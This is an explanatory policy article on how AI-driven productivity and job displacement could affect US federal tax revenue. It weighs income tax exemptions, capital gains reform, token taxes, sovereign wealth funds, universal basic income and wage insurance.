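The Yale Budget Lab's John Iselin and Ryan Nunn estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). That is three times the exemption's minimum cost, about half the cost of a zero rate on everyone's first $54,000, and a little over a tenth of the current deficit. In their slow scenario, revenue in 2030 barely changes, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

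Reason (2026) estimates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, about the boost seen during the internet boom, would raise revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. The 2036 increase would cover only a fifth of the deficit expected that year.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) think an exceptional productivity boom could reduce the deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but that side effects could undo more than half of this reduction. For example, displaced workers would need support, and people who lived longer would collect Social Security for longer.

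Much of the budget improvement in such projections comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, rather than from taxes. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, AI adds half a point a year to the growth of productivity (measured here as output from a given amount of labor and capital), and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP than it would otherwise be. Slower spending growth accounts for 30 of those 39 points, and revenue that grows faster than the economy accounts for only 2. To achieve those spending savings, Congress would have to let retirees' benefits and many public services fall behind everyone else's income for three decades, which it has rarely done.

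If the exemption's cost stayed constant as a share of GDP, the $70 billion version would add roughly 7 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP over 30 years, before interest. The $400 billion version would add nearly 40 points, which would use up the entire gain.

Economic growth from AI could plausibly pay for an inexpensive exemption, but the revenue would come after the tax cut and might not come at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (2024), the Congressional Budget Office declined to predict even whether AI would raise or lower federal revenue.

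### When wages turn into profits

Suppose a company pays an unmarried office worker $75,000. Including the employer's payroll tax, she costs the company about $80,700. The federal government collects about $19,100 of that: $7,670 in income tax and the rest in payroll tax. Then suppose AI does her work for almost nothing, and the $80,700 becomes profit. The corporate tax rate is 21 percent, and the top rate on dividends and long-term capital gains is 23.8 percent.

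| What happens to the $80,700 | Federal tax | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays a worker | $19,100 | 24% |
| The company pays a dividend to a top-rate shareholder | $32,100 | 40% |
| The company keeps the profit, and shareholders don't sell | $17,000 | 21% |
| The company spends it on equipment that it can deduct at once | $0 that year | 0% |

The government can tax the same profit twice, so profit can bring in more tax than wages do if it reaches a rich shareholder promptly. This is easy to miss when comparing the 37 percent top rate on wages with the 21 percent corporate rate, as Axios does.

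Shareholders usually don't pay tax on their returns as they earn them. Retirement accounts and charities own many shares and pay no tax on the dividends. Other shareholders owe no tax on their gains until they sell, and if they die first, the law cancels the tax. *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax* (Gioino, 2026) cites a study which found that Americans accrued about $116 trillion in capital gains between 1954 and 2021, less than a fifth of which ever appeared on a tax return as a realized gain. AI companies are also spending heavily on data centers, and the computers inside them count as equipment for tax purposes.

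Allowing for all this, Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect only about 15 percent of new capital income from AI, compared with an average of 25.9 percent of the income of the top fifth of households. In their most extreme scenario, productivity growth rises by a full point a year, many people lose their jobs permanently, and all the gains go to capital owners. Federal debt in that scenario is lower after 30 years by 49 percent of GDP. If the same gains went to high earners' wages as well as to capital, it would be lower by 94 percent of GDP.

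Iselin and Nunn reach a similar result over a shorter period. Their $216 billion figure would roughly double if workers kept their current share of national income.

The revenue loss also depends on whose wages AI replaces. If a million single people earning $52,000 lost their jobs, the government would lose about $12 billion a year in income and payroll taxes, compared with nearly $48 billion if they earned $150,000. The bottom half pay so little income tax that AI could eliminate many of their jobs without reducing income tax revenue much. The government would instead collect less payroll tax and spend more on benefits.

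*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base would erode only if labor's share fell dramatically for many years, and that this is very unlikely because displaced workers will find other jobs. That is probably right for the next few years, and even the Yale projection shows revenue rising. But a much smaller shift would spoil a plan that relied on AI revenue. If 10 percent of national income were taxed at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent, the government would lose about $350 billion a year, five times the minimum cost of the exemption.

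### How far labor taxes could fall

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what happens to government revenue if labor's share keeps shrinking. They start with the most that any tax on labor could raise as a share of the economy's output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labor's share, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes reduce their take-home pay. The top of the fraction limits the tax to what workers earn, and the bottom accounts for them earning less when the tax is high.

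With ε at 0.5 and capital getting a third of income, roughly as now, the maximum is 50 percent of output. If capital got two thirds, it would be 29 percent, and if capital got nine tenths, less than 10 percent. American governments at all levels collect about 25 percent of GDP in taxes. In principle, then, labor taxes could support today's government even if workers' share of income halved. But that would require a tax of about 75 percent on wages, so governments would need another source of revenue long before then. (The formula gives a share of output. If AI made the economy several times larger, labor taxes could still bring in more dollars than they do now.)

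Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption instead. Rich people pay a consumption tax when they spend, whether the money comes from wages, old share gains or a loan against their shares, and the tax doesn't penalize saving. But people with no income pay it too. At a rate of 20 percent, someone who buys $15,000 worth of goods pays $3,000 in tax, and an income tax exemption would not return any of it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore pair the tax with an equal payment to everyone, a form of basic income.

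They also consider a later stage in which AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they produce, so people consume little of it. Governments would then have to tax the systems' capital directly. The suggested rate, about 4 percent a year, depends on how much people value income now over income later. This scenario is very speculative and has no bearing on a tax cut in the next few years. The Brookings page *Public finance in the age of AI* discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic.

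### Khosla's plan

Unlike Bezos, the investor Vinod Khosla has explicitly linked an exemption to AI. He wants to abolish income tax for everyone earning less than $100,000 from 2030 and pay for it by taxing capital gains at the same rates as wages. He argues that AI "will favor capital over labor", so a lower rate for capital no longer makes sense. Khosla was OpenAI's first institutional backer and would probably pay more tax under this plan.

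He told Fortune (2026) that the plan could be "tax neutral" and take 125 million people off the tax roll. Many of those people already owe nothing. Gioino's estimate that households below $100,000 pay $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in income tax is far too high. In IRS data for 2022, filers below roughly $100,000 paid about 13 percent of the total, which would be around $280 billion a year.

Even that is probably more than his tax on capital gains would raise. If investors made a profit of $1 trillion in a year from selling shares and other assets, raising the top rate from 20 to 37 percent would bring in at most $170 billion more, assuming they sold as much as before. They would probably sell less. In 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated that a top rate of 39.6 percent on gains, for people with incomes above $1 million, would lose $33 billion over ten years. Also ending the rule that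 cancels the tax at death would turn that loss into a gain of $113 billion, still far below the cost of Khosla's exemption.

If AI did what Khosla expects and gains reached $3 trillion a year, the same increase could bring in more, up to $510 billion. His plan therefore suits an AI boom better than today's economy, which may be why he set it to start in 2030. It still has the two main defects of Bezos's idea. A strict limit would cost a single person about $13,000 for earning one dollar too much, and people without wages would get nothing.

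### Yang and taxes on AI

Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, supports Bezos's exemption. According to VladTV's *Andrew Yang* (2026), he argues that taxing labor discourages companies from hiring, and that the government should tax AI and robots instead. Bezos offered the exemption in place of basic income, but Congress could exempt low earners and also send everyone a check.

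Yang's argument about hiring is a better case for a payroll tax cut than for Bezos's proposal. Employers pay half the payroll tax directly, but an income tax exemption would leave their costs unchanged unless workers accepted lower wages. Dynan and colleagues say that abolishing payroll taxes would make labor about 15 percent cheaper. Abolishing them would also weaken the idea that workers have earned their Social Security benefits.

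Many current proposals for taxing AI involve tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges researchers to study a tax on them as a way to replace lost labor taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only to final consumers. If a law firm used AI to draft a will, the firm would pay no tax on the tokens, but the client would pay tax on the bill. Taxing the firm's tokens, or its computers, would discourage it from using a tool that makes it more productive.

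*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds in an economic model that an AI tax reduces inequality more if the government pays out the revenue as a basic income than if it uses the revenue to subsidize labor. An income tax exemption for workers is closer to a labor subsidy than to a basic income.

A token tax would probably not raise much for now. To raise $70 billion a year at a 10 percent rate, it would need $700 billion in annual sales of taxable AI services, almost certainly far more than Americans buy today. It could also drive customers to foreign models. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the defense technology founder Palmer Luckey, who raises this objection and also says the tax would require the government to monitor how people use AI.

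The Tax Foundation's more basic objection is that existing taxes already reach AI. Companies pay tax on their profits, investors pay when they sell shares, and data centers pay property tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because of its data centers (Fortune, 2026). This is a good argument against a special AI tax, but only to the extent that existing taxes work well. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* concludes from the scenarios of Dynan and colleagues that how the government taxes capital matters more than whether it taxes AI. ITEP's *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026) likewise endorses no single AI tax, and its options include higher taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations.

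### Public ownership and the AI companies' ideas

Instead of taxing AI companies' profits, the government could own part of the companies and pay the returns to the public. Alaska does something similar with oil money, and its fund paid each resident $1,606 in 2019.

A national fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. If it could pay out 4 percent of its value each year, it would need about $1.75 trillion to cover the minimum cost of Bezos's exemption, $8.5 trillion to give every American $1,000 a year, and about $128 trillion to give them $15,000, which is well above the value of the US stock market.

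Dynan and colleagues see some advantages in government share ownership over a tax. Companies work hard to reduce their taxes but want to reward their shareholders, and a later Congress might find it harder to give away shares than to cut a tax rate. The government would have to get the shares first, and if it borrowed to buy them, taxpayers would lose money whenever the returns fell short of the interest. It would also have to decide whether to buy into private companies, where much of the early profit from AI arises, and whether politicians could influence companies whose shares it held.

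In April 2026 OpenAI warned in a policy paper that the tax code and safety net are unprepared for AI that surpasses the smartest humans. Fortune (2026) called the paper's overlap with Khosla's plan "hard to miss". Altman has also suggested "Universal Basic Compute", which would give people a share of AI computing power instead of cash, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"*. A displaced worker would have to sell or use that share before it could help pay the rent.

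Anthropic has been less specific. In 2025 it published a list of options from outside researchers, including token taxes and a sovereign wealth fund, without endorsing them. Dynan and colleagues quote its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that billionaires should support a good version of progressive taxation because otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". He is arguing for higher taxes on people like himself, but his argument is not yet detailed enough for anyone to estimate its effect on revenue.

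### Musk's universal high income

About a month before his "Bravo" to Bezos, Musk posted that "Universal HIGH INCOME" through federal checks was the best response to unemployment caused by AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the post drew more than 32 million views within hours. Musk expects AI to cause the unemployment that Bezos says won't happen.

Musk did not name an amount. If "high" meant $50,000 for each adult, the checks would cost about $13 trillion a year, or two fifths of current US GDP. He argued that the checks would not cause inflation because AI and robots would make output grow much faster than the money supply.

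*What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, on the website of the basic income scholar Karl Widerquist, calls it possible but "wishful thinking" that extra production would keep the checks from raising prices. More production does hold down prices, but the extra goods would have to be available when people spent the checks and be the goods people wanted. If robots made cheap furniture while everyone used the money to bid for the same apartments in Queens, rents would rise. Congress could limit the risk by funding the checks with taxes instead of new money, but Musk's post did not mention taxes.

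### Insuring workers against lower wages

Congress could also help displaced workers without deciding which forecast is right. Until 2022 the government ran a wage insurance program for some workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. For up to two years it paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages, within limits.

Suppose an office worker on $75,000 loses her job to AI and finds another that pays $45,000. An exemption for the bottom half would save her $3,220 a year. Wage insurance on the same formula, without the old limits, would pay her $15,000 a year. If AI created the labor shortage Bezos predicts, few people would claim benefits, so the program would cost little. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that the trade program substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run.

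Proving that AI caused a particular layoff would be difficult, so Congress might have to cover other job losses too, at a higher cost. Wage insurance pays only people who find new work. Unemployment insurance covers some of the others, typically paying about half of their old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Neither would help a graduate who never gets a first job, although the evidence of harm from AI is so far strongest for young workers.
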